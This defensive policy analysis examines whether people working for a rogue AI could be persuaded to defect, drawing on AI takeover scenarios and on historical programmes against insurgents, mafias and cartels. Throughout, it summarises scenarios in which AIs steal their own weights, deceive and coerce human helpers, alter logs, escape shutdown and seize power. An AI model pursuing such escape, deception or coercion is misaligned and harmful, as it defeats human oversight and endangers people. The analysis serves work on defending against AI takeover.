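# Could people recruited by a rogue AI be induced to defect?

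## Why a rogue AI might need people, and which people it might recruit

A rogue AI is an AI system that acts outside human control and against the wishes of those responsible for it. Several researchers have described in detail how such a system might take power. In most of their scenarios, the AI can write software, trade on markets and hold thousands of conversations at once, but for months or years it has too few robots to do physical work such as laying floors or driving vans. It also has no legal name to put on a lease. It therefore finds people to do these things for it. This report calls them recruits, whether or not they know whom they work for.

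The people working for a rogue AI are a weak point because they can reveal what they know, such as the location of a warehouse they rented for it. States have long used the same weakness against human enemies. Governments fighting insurgencies have run defection programmes, which are standing offers of safety, leniency or money to members of a hostile group who change sides, and Italian prosecutors convicted mafia members with the testimony of other members. If defenders could do the same with people working for an AI, those people could betray it for as long as it depended on them, and a government would want its offer ready beforehand. Otherwise, the government would do better to put the effort into guarding laboratories and data centres.

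Hardly anyone has written about exactly this question. A few takeover scenarios mention human helpers, but only briefly, and they were written for other purposes. They are still the place to start, because they give some idea of what jobs the helpers would do, how much each would know, and how long the AI would continue to need them.

### The work that needs a person

An AI could arrange a good deal without any help. Karnofsky (2022), in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, points out that people can rent cloud servers without showing up in person, so an AI could pose as a customer, sign an agreement digitally, and pay by bank transfer or cryptocurrency. People also already do physical work remotely, including operating factories, driving cars and performing surgery. According to *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 5*, a generally capable AI could do the same, given suitable actuators (the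 motors and arms that turn a signal into movement).

But until factories turn out enough robots, people have to build the early ones, carry them to the site, plug them in and repair them. Other jobs require a person's identity or authorized access, since a landlord wants a tenant with papers and a secure laboratory admits only its own staff. AI agents can already hire people for simple tasks through online marketplaces like the one that Built In's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’* describes.

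### Helpers in the takeover scenarios

Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, wrote one of the earlier accounts to discuss human helpers in any detail. He imagines that a company trains a human-level AI and can then run several hundred million copies of it for about a year on the computing power used to train it. The copies coordinate against people. Most of them run in a few places that governments could attack or shut down, so they want what he calls an "AI headquarters", property where they can safely operate servers and factories. To get it, they recruit human allies through manipulation, deception, blackmail and other threats, or through honest promises of good treatment once the AIs are in charge. The AIs give these allies inventions or instructions for making money, and the allies rent servers and buy property in their own names. Other people build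 robots with hidden back doors, some of them without knowing it.

Karnofsky thinks the authorities could find the headquarters very hard to detect because it officially belongs to people. But an ally who owns the site could also let in the police. Karnofsky does not discuss this possibility, and no ally in his account changes sides. He also does not say when the allies stop mattering. In his account, the headquarters grows until it has enough weapons and human friends that governments hesitate to attack it. By then, an informer who reveals the address tells them little they do not already know.

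He also sketches a world with few AIs, in which a single escaped system breaks into some servers, recruits a handful of allies and makes money, until those allies are running a huge number of copies of it. To outsiders, this might look like some people renting servers for a trading business. Because the AI would rely heavily on a few people, this is probably the case in which one defector could do the most damage to it.

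*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) mentions human helpers in only one sentence. It says that if robotics has not advanced far enough for an AI to do without human labour, the AI could still pay individuals or companies to complete tasks, secretly influence leaders and public opinion, and hack critical infrastructure. The paper also argues that an AI with a strong drive to preserve itself has a reason to end its dependence on people, because people can switch it off. A mutually beneficial deal between the AI and humanity would therefore probably hold only until the AI had the means to take over. This warning applies with more force to a single recruit, who has much less to bargain with than humanity as a whole. An AI does have a reason to pay its recruits promptly, since others will hear how it treats them, but only while it still needs new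 ones.

In *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 years*, a story by the AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer (2025), an AI called U3 secretly gains control of the company that built it and spreads copies of itself across the world. *What if Agent-4 breaks out*, a comparison of several such stories, describes how U3 uses people. U3 designs biological weapons in simulation, mainly a mould made of mirror-image versions of life's ordinary molecules, and tricks scientists into running the laboratory tests by letting them think they are working on a cure for Alzheimer's disease. It also seeks out criminal groups and cults that it can easily manipulate. It vaccinates them, releases its pathogens in 30 major cities, and has them help set up industrial bases so that it can rebuild faster than the human survivors.

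The scientists have nothing to confess, as far as they know. The gangs and cults presumably know much more, but the vaccine gives them a stronger reason than pay could to stay with U3, because after the release they would face a plague without its protection. They also have little time for second thoughts. In the story, U3 releases the pathogens in June 2026 and defeats the remaining resistance by the end of that year, helped by robotics that the story assumes is already advanced. No helper turns on U3 in the story. The only people who change sides are survivors who surrender to U3, which offers them vaccines and mould-resistant crops in return.

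In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute imagine an AI that uses a more varied group of people. According to SuperSummary's study guide to the book, the AI, Sable, steals its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from its developer, Galvanic, and quietly gathers resources for some months. Its copies befriend isolated people, run social media personas through human proxies, take remote freelance jobs behind AI-generated video, and supply criminal organisations with sophisticated tools. A human intermediary houses advanced robots for Sable in a remote barn. Sable also bribes researchers and funds questionable labs abroad to gain access to biology laboratories. A virus escapes from an institute in San Francisco, partly because some neighbours were playing the bagpipes on a dare from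 an AI cult.

The person in the Sable story who comes closest to giving evidence against Sable is a researcher whom the authorities arrest over the virus. He claims that his AI suggested the project to him, as a virus that would cure several diseases, but the logs show the model repeatedly warning him against the plan. Sable had earlier altered logs at Galvanic to cover its tracks, so it may have altered these too. The researcher is hardly a defector, since he speaks only after his arrest and believes he is describing a tool he used.

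Sable also needs people for longer than U3 does. It chooses a virus that lets it decide whom to save, because it still depends on infrastructure that human workers run. Six months after the outbreak, a tenth of humanity is dead. A year later, factories begin making androids to replace the dead, and more robots appear as more people fall ill. Sable learns to redesign itself safely only about three years after leaving the laboratory, and soon afterwards it needs neither the people nor the androids.

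Unlike Sable and U3, the AI in the "race" ending of *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, hardly has to hide. The American government sets up special economic zones to speed a military build-up against China and lets an AI called Agent-5 plan them. Enormous salaries and shares in the companies attract workers who have lost their jobs to automation. Agent-5 uses smartphones and augmented-reality glasses to instruct them in every detail of building the factories, because its designs are generations ahead of anything they know. By the end of 2028 the new factories are producing a million robots a month. By late 2029 people realise that they are obsolete, and in mid-2030 Agent-5's successor kills nearly all of them.

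These workers know that an AI gives the orders, but neither they nor the government that approved the zones knows its aim. A builder with doubts in 2028 would have nobody to defect to, because the officials who might listen to him almost always accept Agent-5's recommendations. By the time most people in this scenario notice a conflict, no opposing side is left to make him an offer.

AI Futures Project also has Agent-5 succeed through ordinary lobbying and office politics, done extremely well, rather than through hypnotic powers. The group is unsure whether even a superintelligence could persuade a typical person, through a computer terminal, to betray their country. An AI that could talk anyone into anything could also talk recruits out of leaving, so government offers to them would be useless. If persuasion has limits, recruits keep their ordinary reasons for staying or going.

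*AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline* is another writer's variation on the same scenario, in which weaker AIs are loose. From mid-2026, AIs roughly as skilled as human professionals copy themselves across cloud services, and by April 2027 there are about a million of them. Many countries make it a crime to pay or assist these AIs in any way, while a few welcome the extra labour. New rules require cloud companies to verify their customers, but the AIs get round the checks by hacking, or by getting help from people and organisations "via payment, persuasion, deception, or coercion". A movement for AI rights also attracts a few million human activists. One reader objected that AIs of about human ability would put far more of their early effort into building power bases among people. The author agreed that some might, and suggested that the rights movement was something like a power base.

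The same scenario has the clearest case of a helper who finds out whom he has been serving and must decide what to do. A cloud provider notices several accounts that buy large amounts of computing power with cryptocurrency and run extremely heavy workloads, and works out that the customer may be a highly capable AI. Reporting this would probably lead to confiscation without compensation, so the provider, or one of its employees, extracts the model's weights and sells access to them on the dark web. This betrays the AI in a sense, but it doesn't help the state, and soon anyone with enough computing power can run the model. Better terms for reporting the AI might have changed the decision.

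In AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), the newest of these scenarios, an AI recruits governments. After the United States orders its developer to shut it down, the AI, called Agent-4, leaks its own weights online and writes to the leaders of several dozen countries. It offers them technology to keep pace with America and, for those open to it, personal and political advantage. It also strengthens hackers, terrorist organisations and criminal syndicates, and works with a small number of terrorist groups that begin synthesising viruses. But it helps the police in some of its host countries too, and crime there falls sharply, so criminals who relied on Agent-4 would have reason to question whether they could trust it.

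The American reply comes close to a defection offer between states. The United States threatens any government that harbours Agent-4 with trade restrictions and the expulsion of its diplomats. It offers governments that open their large data centres to inspection a share of 15% of America's AI computing power and access to a more trustworthy model. The closest allies accept quickly, and a number of other countries follow. More than a dozen refuse, including Brazil, India and Russia, because accepting would make them dependent on the United States. The governments that accept have not yet taken Agent-4 in, so the offer keeps them from joining it, but no government that has joined defects. Later the AIs privately agree to divide the resources of space among themselves. Several of the regimes that trusted them fall, realising too late that the AIs had betrayed them, in a national-scale version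 of the broken deal that Bengio and colleagues warn of.

Two further stories in *What if Agent-4 breaks out* differ sharply in how much the AI involves people. In one, an AI named Clippy exploits a software bug to take over a billion devices and can wipe out humanity with self-replicating nanomachines. The story mentions no human helpers. In the other, an AI named ALICE gains ground through threats and scams, and some people come to worship it as a "digital god". Whether a rogue AI needs people therefore depends on assumptions about robotics and hacking, and if it doesn't need them, the question of defection doesn't arise.

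Yudkowsky and Soares explain in *Why did you pick this setup?* that they chose Sable's route because it was plausible and easy to write, and that any particular guess about the path is likely to be wrong. Writers who set out to show how humanity could lose also have little reason to dwell on an accomplice who loses his nerve, so their silence about defection is very poor evidence that recruits would stay loyal. Their stories are slightly better evidence of which people an AI might recruit, because writers who imagine quite different machines repeatedly include front men for property, laboratory workers, builders and criminals. But these writers also read one another, so the overlap is still only weak evidence.

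### Four kinds of recruit

The *Rogue Replication Timeline* sorts helpers by how an AI obtains them. Defenders would care more about what recruits know and what keeps them working for the AI. Recruits fall into four kinds based on those two factors.

Unwitting taskers do not know that they are working for a rogue AI. Strictly speaking, a tasker takes single paid jobs, usually online, and has no lasting tie to the employer. Sable's bagpipers barely fit this definition because they played on a dare. Clymer's Alzheimer's researchers and the builders in *AI 2027* have steadier jobs, but they belong in this group because they too do not know the purpose of their work, and a defender would have to address that ignorance first.

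Some paid helpers know they are working for a rogue AI and do it for money or some other benefit. The clearest example is the allies Karnofsky describes, who buy property in return for profitable inventions. The man with the barn may be another, depending on what Sable told him. Coerced helpers also know who they are working for, or know enough, but they work under threat. Karnofsky mentions political leaders and the heads of companies that run many AIs as likely targets, and *AI 2027* suggests that a stubborn official might be blackmailed.

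Committed believers think the AI deserves to win, or at least deserves their service. They include cultists and ALICE's worshippers, but not campaigners for AI rights unless they do work for a rogue AI. Most of the activists in the *Rogue Replication Timeline* may never do such work, and a government that treated them all as recruits would drive some of them to volunteer for the AIs.

People can move from one category to another. A courier who guesses the truth and keeps taking the money becomes a knowing paid helper. If he breaks the law on the job, his employer can also coerce him by threatening to expose him. The vaccinated gangs in Clymer's story start with something like a bargain and later can't get out of it.

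### What counts as defection

Defection means leaving an employer or armed group and helping its opponents, at least by giving them information. Three other acts can be mistaken for it.

A recruit who quits stops answering messages and tells no one. The AI has to find a replacement, which may take a few minutes, and the defenders learn nothing. Someone who refuses a first offer never worked for the AI and can describe only the approach. The governments that chose American computing power over Agent-4 refused in this way. A landlord, a bank clerk, or a tasker who thinks a parcel is odd can report a suspicion without quitting or knowing what is going on. The tasker defects if he then learns what the parcels are for, gives up the work, and tells investigators where he took the others.

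The 2026 scenario also has a whistleblower, who leaks a memo about Agent-4's hidden aims to the *New York Times*, exposing the company that built the AI. But Agent-4 never recruited the whistleblower in any meaningful sense, and the laws that protect employees who report their employers might not protect someone who had knowingly taken money from a rogue AI.

All of these acts could hurt an AI, and reports of suspicion may be easier to obtain and more common than defections. But a large number of reports would not prove that amnesties can persuade people who already know they are guilty of something to defect.

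### When a recruit would gain by defecting

For a recruit who does know, a simple comparison sets out the choice. He gains by defecting when

qR − (1 − q)P − dL > W − aP

where the symbols have these meanings:

- q is the chance that the state keeps its promise.
- R is the value to the recruit of what the state offers, such as freedom, money or protection.
- P is the punishment.
- d is the chance of retaliation, and L is the loss it would cause him.
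- W is the value of staying, which includes pay and anything else he gets from the work.
- a is the chance that the authorities catch him if he stays.

The left side is what the recruit can expect from defecting. He gets the reward with probability q; otherwise the state breaks its word and punishes him. He risks revenge in either case. The right side is what he can expect from carrying on, less the risk of arrest. This is an illustration, not an established model of how defectors behave. It assumes that the recruit weighs good and bad outcomes by their probability. It also assumes that he faces the same punishment whether the police catch him or the state breaks its promise, though a judge might well be more lenient if the state had broken its promise.

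Even so, a little algebra brings out two things that are easy to miss. Solving for q gives the least trust in the state that would make defection worthwhile:

q > (W + dL + (1 − a)P) / (R + P)

If the right side is one or more, the government's promise is not enough to make the recruit defect, even if the government is certain to keep it. This happens when the value of staying plus the expected harm from retaliation is at least as great as the reward plus the expected harm from capture. The government would then have to raise the reward, protect the recruit better or catch more of those who stay.

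The other result is that a heavier penalty makes both choices worse for the recruit: staying, because he may get caught, and defecting, because the government may break its promise and punish him. It pushes him towards defecting only if a is greater than 1 − q, that is, if the police are more likely to catch him than the government is to break its promise. Otherwise, laws like those in the *Rogue Replication Timeline*, which criminalise any help to a rogue AI, would give people who have already helped one more reason to keep quiet. They might still deter newcomers, who face a different calculation.

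The comparison applies differently to each of the four kinds of recruit. It fits a knowing paid helper best, since pay makes up most of W and a government can try to outbid it. For a coerced helper, the large term is dL. For a believer, W may be so high that no reward on offer comes close, at least until his belief weakens. An unwitting tasker doesn't make the comparison, because he doesn't know whom he works for. Someone has to tell him, and he has to believe it, before the size of the reward can matter.

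The symbol q covers only whether the state will keep its word. W already reflects whether the AI will keep its own, because much of what a recruit hopes to gain by staying may be a promise about the future. If Bengio and colleagues are right about how long such bargains last, W falls as the robots multiply, and a recruit who understood that would want to leave early. Waiting could also make a reward for defecting harder to get. In Clymer's scenario, civilisation is collapsing by the time the gangs might begin to worry about their own usefulness, and hardly any government is left to offer them R.

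## The case that recruits could be turned: what worked against insurgents and mafias

Guerrilla armies, mafias and price-fixing cartels all need their members to keep quiet, yet governments have persuaded members of each to talk. They did it by paying, forgiving or protecting those who talked, and usually also by making life harder for those who stayed. These members had much stronger ties to their groups than a man who rents a warehouse for money has to the AI that hired him.

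The case for optimism starts from a weakness that hidden organisations share. They have to let some people know where things are and who does what, and keep them all content or frightened for as long as the secret matters. A government that fails to win over nineteen of them can still learn from the twentieth where the servers are. It doesn't have to inspire anyone either, since many of the people who changed sides in the cases below were simply tired, hungry or scared, and had heard there was a way out.

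### How a defection programme works

South Vietnam ran a very large programme of this kind, *Chieu Hoi* ("Open Arms"), from 1963. *The Chieu Hoi Program in South Vietnam, 1963-1971* (Koch, 1973) describes in unusual detail how it worked. Koch helped to develop the programme in the field before writing the report for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute.

A government first has to make its offer known. In Vietnam, aircraft dropped leaflets and safe-conduct passes, and loudspeakers, radio and later television carried the same message. The government also sent armed teams of defectors from the Viet Cong, the communist guerrillas of the south, into contested villages to talk to families with a son still on the other side. Some defectors returned to their old units to bring out others. Douglas Pike, an American specialist on the Viet Cong, believed that about half of all defections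 came through contacts like these, sometimes over months, rather than from a lone guerrilla turning up at an army post.

Recruits also need a safe way to surrender. A man who approaches a patrol to give himself up may get shot, so in Malaya the government's leaflets explained exactly how to do it. In South Vietnam, about 4,000 Viet Cong surrendered in a single province in November 1964, after a propaganda campaign that local officials hadn't been told about. The officials had no food or beds ready, and most of the 4,000 left within a week. The episode showed the need for guarded reception centres, which South Vietnam eventually built in all 44 provinces.

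Next, interrogators question the defector to get information while it is still current and to find out whether he is genuine. For years the South Vietnamese government made little use of what defectors knew. In 1967 the American command assigned an intelligence officer to each region to make sure the right people did the questioning, and by that autumn its intelligence staff said that most of their valuable information came from defectors.

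The information should then lead to a result such as an arrest, an arms cache or another defection. A defector in Vietnam could volunteer to guide troops to hidden weapons, which earned him a reward and showed that his defection was sincere. The British in Malaya went further and required surrendered insurgents to act against their old comrades in ways that would make it very hard to rejoin them.

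Finally, defectors need a home and a way to support themselves. In Vietnam they took a 72-hour political course and could learn a simple trade. After 45 to 60 days they left with a small allowance and a six-month draft deferment. Those who couldn't safely go home might get a plot and building materials in a special hamlet. Resettlement was one of the weaker parts of the programme. Employers distrusted former guerrillas, officials lost interest in defectors after counting them, and the hamlets were easy targets for reprisals. Besides harming the defectors themselves, poor resettlement can discourage others from defecting, because they find out how earlier defectors have fared.

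### Malaya

The British and Malayan governments fought a communist insurgency from 1948 to 1960 and offered generous terms to anyone who left it. *The Malayan Emergency in Retrospect* (Komer, 1972) lists rewards of $875 for an ordinary soldier, $2,300 for a platoon leader and $28,000 for the chairman of the party's Central Committee. Even $875 could be more than a labourer saved in a lifetime. Informers whose tips led to a capture or a killing received about 78% of these sums. One informer who gave away a camp received $20,000 for the fourteen insurgents killed in the air strike on it. The police demanded full cooperation in return for the reward.

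Some insurgents also earned rewards by killing colleagues before surrendering. A British minister told Parliament that killing an armed insurgent would always earn much less than capturing one (Hansard, 1954), but the authorities still paid 41 of these rewards between January 1952 and October 1954, according to a later answer in Hansard.

Over the twelve years, government forces killed 6,710 insurgents and captured 1,287, and another 2,702 surrendered, about a quarter of the total. Surrenders rose to 251 in 1949, fell to 147 in 1950, when the government seemed to be losing, and peaked at 372 in 1953, when it was clearly winning. Komer attributes the slow start to the government's inability to protect people. He argues that above a certain sum, a defector cared less about the money than about which side could hide him from the other, and that until the government could do that, the programme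 "got nowhere". In the terms of the earlier comparison, raising R wastes money while d stays high.

The guerrilla command damaged itself further by trying to stop the losses. It made picking up a government leaflet punishable by death and set sentries to watch other sentries. Komer concludes that surrenders contributed to the government's victory far out of proportion to their number, partly because they hurt guerrilla morale and partly because defectors' information led to many of the captures and killings.

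He had run the American pacification effort in Vietnam, so he had a stake in the subject, but he doesn't credit the rewards with winning the war in Malaya. The government also moved half a million ethnic Chinese squatters into guarded villages, controlled the food supply and led the country to independence. None of the insurgents who surrendered between 1949 and 1951 gave hunger as the reason, but 29% of those who surrendered in early 1955 did. Their movement also had no foreign support and hardly any following outside one ethnic minority. So the Malayan record is good evidence that an offer can bring people out of an organisation already under heavy pressure, but much weaker evidence that it can do so when the organisation is doing well.

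### South Vietnam

Chieu Hoi was much larger. By the end of 1971 the official count had passed 194,000 "ralliers", its word for people who came over voluntarily. In Koch's yearly figures, the number of ralliers closely tracks how well the government was doing.

| Year | Ralliers | What was happening |
|---|---|---|
| 1963 | 11,248 | The programme opens; a coup overthrows President Diem in November |
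| 1964 | 5,417 | One government after another falls |
| 1965 | 11,123 | Washington endorses the programme but adds little money |
| 1966 | 20,242 | The agencies involved begin to work together |
| 1967 | 27,178 | The programme gets its own ministry and more American funds |
| 1968 | 18,171 | The communists' Tet Offensive |
| 1969 | 47,023 | The government extends its control over the countryside |
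| 1970 | about 32,600 | The Viet Cong recruit fewer people and rely more on northern troops |
| 1971 | about 20,300 | Fewer guerrillas remain; an unsettled presidential election |

Some of these people were not defectors. American advisers thought that only 8,000 to 10,000 of the first 16,000 or so were genuine. If that proportion held throughout, which nobody knows, the true total would be about 100,000 to 120,000. The figure for the peak year is especially doubtful. In 1968 the government had started paying a bounty nationwide to anyone who persuaded a guerrilla to defect, and in the first half of 1969 officials attributed three-quarters of all defections to these go-betweens. Many of them had persuaded nobody. Staff at the reception centres were offering new arrivals a share of the money to name a sponsor. The government scrapped the bounty that summer. Anyone who designs a paid offer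 to an AI's recruits should expect the same kind of fraud, probably including false confessions from people who never worked for an AI.

The genuine defectors were mostly junior. In surveys from around 1966, the typical defector was between 15 and 25, had at most two years of schooling, had spent less than a year with the Viet Cong and knew little about the organisation beyond his own unit. Very few senior cadres defected, and the government's 1967 promise of careers to match their abilities did little to change that. Only 1,108 Northern soldiers defected between 1967 and 1971, well under 1% of the total.

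Viet Cong defectors left mostly for personal reasons. *Viet Cong Motivation and Morale* (Carrier and Thomson, 1966) drew on interviews with former Viet Cong and on the personnel cards of more than a thousand defectors. According to Koch, it found that people usually left for several reasons at once, including poor food, illness, air attacks, constant supervision, and worry about their families. Few of the defectors knew much about Marxism. Another study Koch cites compared 39 defectors whom the Viet Cong had forced to join with 85 who had volunteered. The median conscript had served seven and a half months before leaving, and the median volunteer three years. The samples are small and leave out everyone who stayed, but the large gap suggests that coerced recruits may leave at the first chance that looks safe.

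Even low-ranking defectors could be useful in large numbers. By 1970 information from defectors accounted for about a fifth of the members of the Viet Cong's political organisation whom the government killed, captured or brought over. Occasionally a single defector made a great difference. In April 1968 Tran Van Dac revealed the plans for a second wave of attacks, which failed completely in early May. Ogden Williams, who directed the American side of the programme, thought that this alone justified that year's spending of about $23 million. Williams was defending his own budget, but there is stronger evidence in a captured assessment from 1971, in which the Viet Cong admitted that in some districts half of the local guerrillas had gone over to the government and the remaining troops could hardly tell friends from enemies.

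Few defectors seem to have gone back. Spot checks found that fewer than 2% had, although there was no proper system for following them up until 1970. During the Tet Offensive, the former guerrillas defended the reception centres, even though many officials had expected them to revolt. But Konrad Kellen, a RAND analyst, believed that there were never enough defections to hurt the enemy seriously and that defections don't win wars. South Vietnam lost the war in 1975 to the North Vietnamese army, whose soldiers had rarely defected.

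### Colombia

Colombia offers better evidence on what happens to people after they leave. Its government has accepted individual deserters from guerrilla groups for many years, as well as paramilitaries who disarmed in groups under deals made by their commanders. By 2016 about 60,000 former fighters had registered with the reintegration agency, according to Colombia Reports' *Education key to keep Colombia's ex-combatants on the straight and narrow* (2016). The figures below combine both groups, so they help show whether people stay out, but not how well an offer persuades them to leave.

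Estimates of how many former fighters return to crime depend on the data used. A Cambridge thesis, *Recidivism among ex-combatants of illegal armed groups in Colombia*, followed 16,834 people who registered in 2006 and found that 7.3% had reoffended within two years. Researchers writing for Good Authority put the share involved in crime at 11% using the attorney general's data, but at 24% once they added what former fighters admitted in a confidential survey. A government that judged such a programme by its arrest records would greatly overestimate its success.

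*Explaining Recidivism of Ex-combatants in Colombia* (Kaplan and Nussio, 2018) examines which former fighters return to crime, matching a representative survey of them with police records of what they later did. The Society Pages, a sociology site, puts the sample at 1,485 and the share who returned to illegal activity at about 20%. Reoffending was most closely associated with antisocial personality traits, weak family ties, little education and the presence of criminal groups nearby. Falling job prospects and threats to a person's safety made surprisingly little difference. People who had joined an armed group for personal motives were more likely to commit crimes afterwards.

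If that last result applies to people who work for an AI, the recruits most easily persuaded to leave by money may also be the most likely to get into trouble again. This would matter less to defenders than it did to Colombia, because a former courier who takes up burglary has still told investigators where the warehouse is. Defenders would worry only if he went back to work for the AI.

Colombia also shows the limits of removing people from the bottom of an organisation. *Ex-combatants and violence in Colombia* (2018) reports that some former mid-ranking commanders went on to lead the criminal groups that succeeded the paramilitaries, and that a new generation of recruits replaced the rank and file. *Chieu Hoi* at least shrank the pool of guerrillas for a time.

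Colombia has also helped people leave ordinary criminal groups, whose members look more like an AI's paid helpers than ideological guerrillas do. *Recidivism Risks in the "Differential Assistance" Process for People Exiting Criminal Groups* (Downing, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) examines their risk of going back. According to UNIDIR, the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, the team interviewed people in Bogotá, Medellín and Cali between April and September 2022 about their time in the group and their return to civilian life. All were in a government exit programme at the time, so the survey is a useful source on the risks people face while they have official support, but a poor one on those who dropped out or never came forward.

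### Italy

Mafia members are in some ways harder to turn than guerrillas. They often grew up together or married into one another's families, they make good money, and their code of *omertà* forbids talking to the authorities. Yet the Italian state's greatest courtroom success against the Sicilian Mafia relied largely on members who broke that code.

The most important defector was Tommaso Buscetta, whom Brazil extradited to Italy in 1984. He had been on the losing side of a mafia war in which his rivals killed two of his sons, and he told the magistrate Giovanni Falcone who belonged to the organisation, how its families fitted together and who made the decisions. Until then, prosecutors had generally treated mafia murders as separate crimes, and many judges doubted that a single organisation existed. The "maxi-trial" opened in Palermo in 1986 with about 475 defendants. At the end of 1987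 the court convicted more than 330 of them, and Italy's highest court upheld the core of the verdict in January 1992.

Buscetta talked before Italy had a proper scheme for people like him. A 1991 law set terms for collaborators of justice, often called *pentiti* ("penitents"), who are members of criminal groups who testify in return for lighter sentences and protection. *Accomplice Witnesses and Organized Crime* (Acconcia, Immordino and colleagues, 2014) uses an agency model, in which a boss has to rely on subordinates whose interests differ from his own, and tests its predictions on Italian data from before and after 1991. The programme appears to have deterred crime and helped prosecutors.

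The law offered leniency, protection and even money, as Acconcia and colleagues note in an earlier version of the study. Such generosity could increase crime, because a subordinate who knows he can always bargain his way out has less to fear from joining. But it also means the boss has to pay him more to keep him quiet, or tell him less. The Italian result suggests that the second effect was larger, though comparing one country before and after one law isn't enough to establish this. After the Mafia murdered Falcone and his colleague Paolo Borsellino in 1992, the state also sent troops to Sicily and made prison conditions much harsher for mafiosi, and those measures probably account for some of the improvement.

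A rogue AI that employs people would be in the same position as a mafia boss. If the state makes a standing offer to defectors, the AI must either outbid it or limit what its recruits know, so that they have less to offer the state. The AI might have plenty of cash for bribes, but it can't grant immunity from prosecution, which a recruit who has broken the law may want more than anything else.

### Cartels and the race to confess

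Governments have found a clever way to break price-fixing cartels, though cartels are much less frightening than the Mafia. Since 1993 the United States has automatically given immunity to the first cartel member that confesses before an investigation begins. The second is not promised immunity and may face the full penalty.

Suppose two firms have fixed prices. Each faces a $10 million fine, but the first to confess pays nothing. The authorities have a 10% chance of finding out by themselves. If the firms trust each other, each has an expected fine of $1 million if it stays silent, which the cartel's profits may easily cover. But if one firm thinks the other is about to confess, silence will cost it $10 million, while racing to confess, with an even chance of getting there first, will cost it $5 million on average. It should therefore race, and so should the other firm once it sees this.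 The authorities can prompt this race without evidence against either firm, as long as each doubts the other.

Nathan Miller (2009), in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, looked for the effect in two decades of American cartel prosecutions. Because nobody can count undiscovered cartels, Miller reasoned from the number of discoveries. If leniency worked, that number should jump when the policy began, as existing cartels broke up, and later fall below its old level because fewer new ones were forming. The records showed that pattern. Miller estimated that the rate at which cartels formed fell by 59% and the rate of detection rose by 62%. Both estimates depend on the assumptions Miller's model makes about undiscovered cartels.

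Laboratory experiments avoid that problem, since the experimenter sees every cartel. In *Fines, Leniency, and Rewards in Antitrust* (2012), Maria Bigoni and colleagues had volunteers play competing sellers who could agree on prices, and varied the rules on confession. Leniency led to fewer cartels than fines alone, but the cartels that still formed held together better. When the experimenters paid people to report, prices fell to the competitive level. In *Trust, Leniency, and Deterrence* (2015), the same group found that a high fine combined with immunity for the first to report strongly deterred cartels even when there was no chance of outside detection. Participants were deterred mainly by the fear that a partner would report them.

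That finding matters for the earlier point that heavy penalties can backfire when a recruit is unlikely to get caught. The chance of capture, a, includes the chance that another recruit talks, so it may be substantial even if the AI is good at hiding. Suppose the police have a 5% chance of finding a given recruit unaided, and ten other people could each identify him and each have a 5% chance of confessing. If these chances are independent, the police have a 1 − 0.95¹¹, or about 43%, chance of learning about him. Each new confession that makes the news would raise that chance.

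The volunteers in the experiments risked only small sums, and nobody was going to kill them for reporting. Firms have lawyers who can tell them exactly what they would gain by confessing. A recruit would need a version of the rule that he could understand without a lawyer, and would need to know that others might confess before him.

### What the successes had in common

These programmes dealt with very different people, but four conditions recur in the places where they did well.

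Defectors knew what they belonged to, because no one serves in a guerrilla band or fixes prices for years by accident. So when Viet Cong members read a leaflet addressed to the Viet Cong, they knew it was meant for them. How much more defectors knew varied enormously, from Buscetta, who described an entire organisation, to a village guerrilla who knew of a few paths and a weapons pit.

They also knew other members. A guerrilla could name the men in his unit and perhaps persuade one of them to follow him. In a cartel, the same knowledge produces the race to confess, since a firm has reason to fear betrayal only by partners who can identify it.

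Most defectors had a grievance or a fear before the government made its offer. Hunger was a major reason for defecting in Malaya, as was losing a war within the Mafia in Sicily. A defection programme can wait for such pressures to build and can sometimes hasten them, as food controls did in Malaya, but there is little evidence that a good offer alone persuades contented people to defect.

The state could also keep its promises. Defections in Vietnam fell sharply when the government collapsed and recovered when it regained control of the countryside, as one would expect if people were judging whether the promise would still hold in a year. Cartel members respond to leniency partly because they have little doubt that the American justice department will still exist and keep its word.

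A capable state and a motive seem the most important of these conditions. The Vietnamese programme was worth running even though the ordinary rallier had little to tell, because each man who left also meant one guerrilla fewer. An AI that can replace a courier in minutes would lose little when he defected, so nearly all the value of his defection would have to come from what he could tell. The record is also biased, because people write about the programmes that seemed to work, and often they are people who ran them.

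### Why the same logic might apply to an AI's recruits

An optimist could still think that an AI's recruits would be easier to turn than guerrillas or mafiosi. A paid helper has no loyalty to the AI beyond his pay. He has no family or childhood ties to it, and leaving it doesn't make him a traitor to his village. The Viet Cong held their men partly through cells of three who lived and fought together, but an AI that hires people one by one over the internet gives them no comrades to let down. In this respect, such recruits resemble the disposable agents whom intelligence services hire online for cheap, deniable jobs such as arson. But the poor results with senior Viet Cong suggest that few committed believers would accept an offer.

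Defecting from a rogue AI might also carry less shame than informing on an insurgency or a mafia. Informers have a bad name in most societies because they betray other people. Someone who reported an AI that was planning to seize power would more likely be seen as a hero, at least if he hadn't done anything too terrible for it first. This is a guess about public opinion, but a government could help a good deal by publicly praising the first few defectors.

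The AI's victory would also threaten the recruits. A Viet Cong cadre could expect a post in the new government, and his belief in victory helped keep him in the movement. In most of the takeover scenarios, the human helpers can expect nothing comparable, and in several they die with everyone else. A recruit who understood that would seem to have a strong reason to leave.

The argument needs some care, though. If the AI wins, it may kill him whether he defected or not, so the danger appears on both sides of his comparison and cancels out. It gives him a reason to defect only to the extent that his own defection makes the AI less likely to win. Call that reduction v and his loss if the AI wins D. The condition for defecting then becomes

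qR − (1 − q)P − dL + vD > W − aP

v is practically zero for any one of the thousands of builders in *AI 2027*, so he has little reason to give up his salary. It could be large for one of the handful of allies who run the servers in Karnofsky's world with few AIs. D is enormous for anyone who cares about his own life or his children's. If he would give up fifty years' pay to prevent the AI's victory, lowering its chance of winning by two percentage points is worth a year's pay to him. So the optimist's case is strongest early on, when the AI has few helpers and each one knows something important, provided someone has convinced them of the danger.

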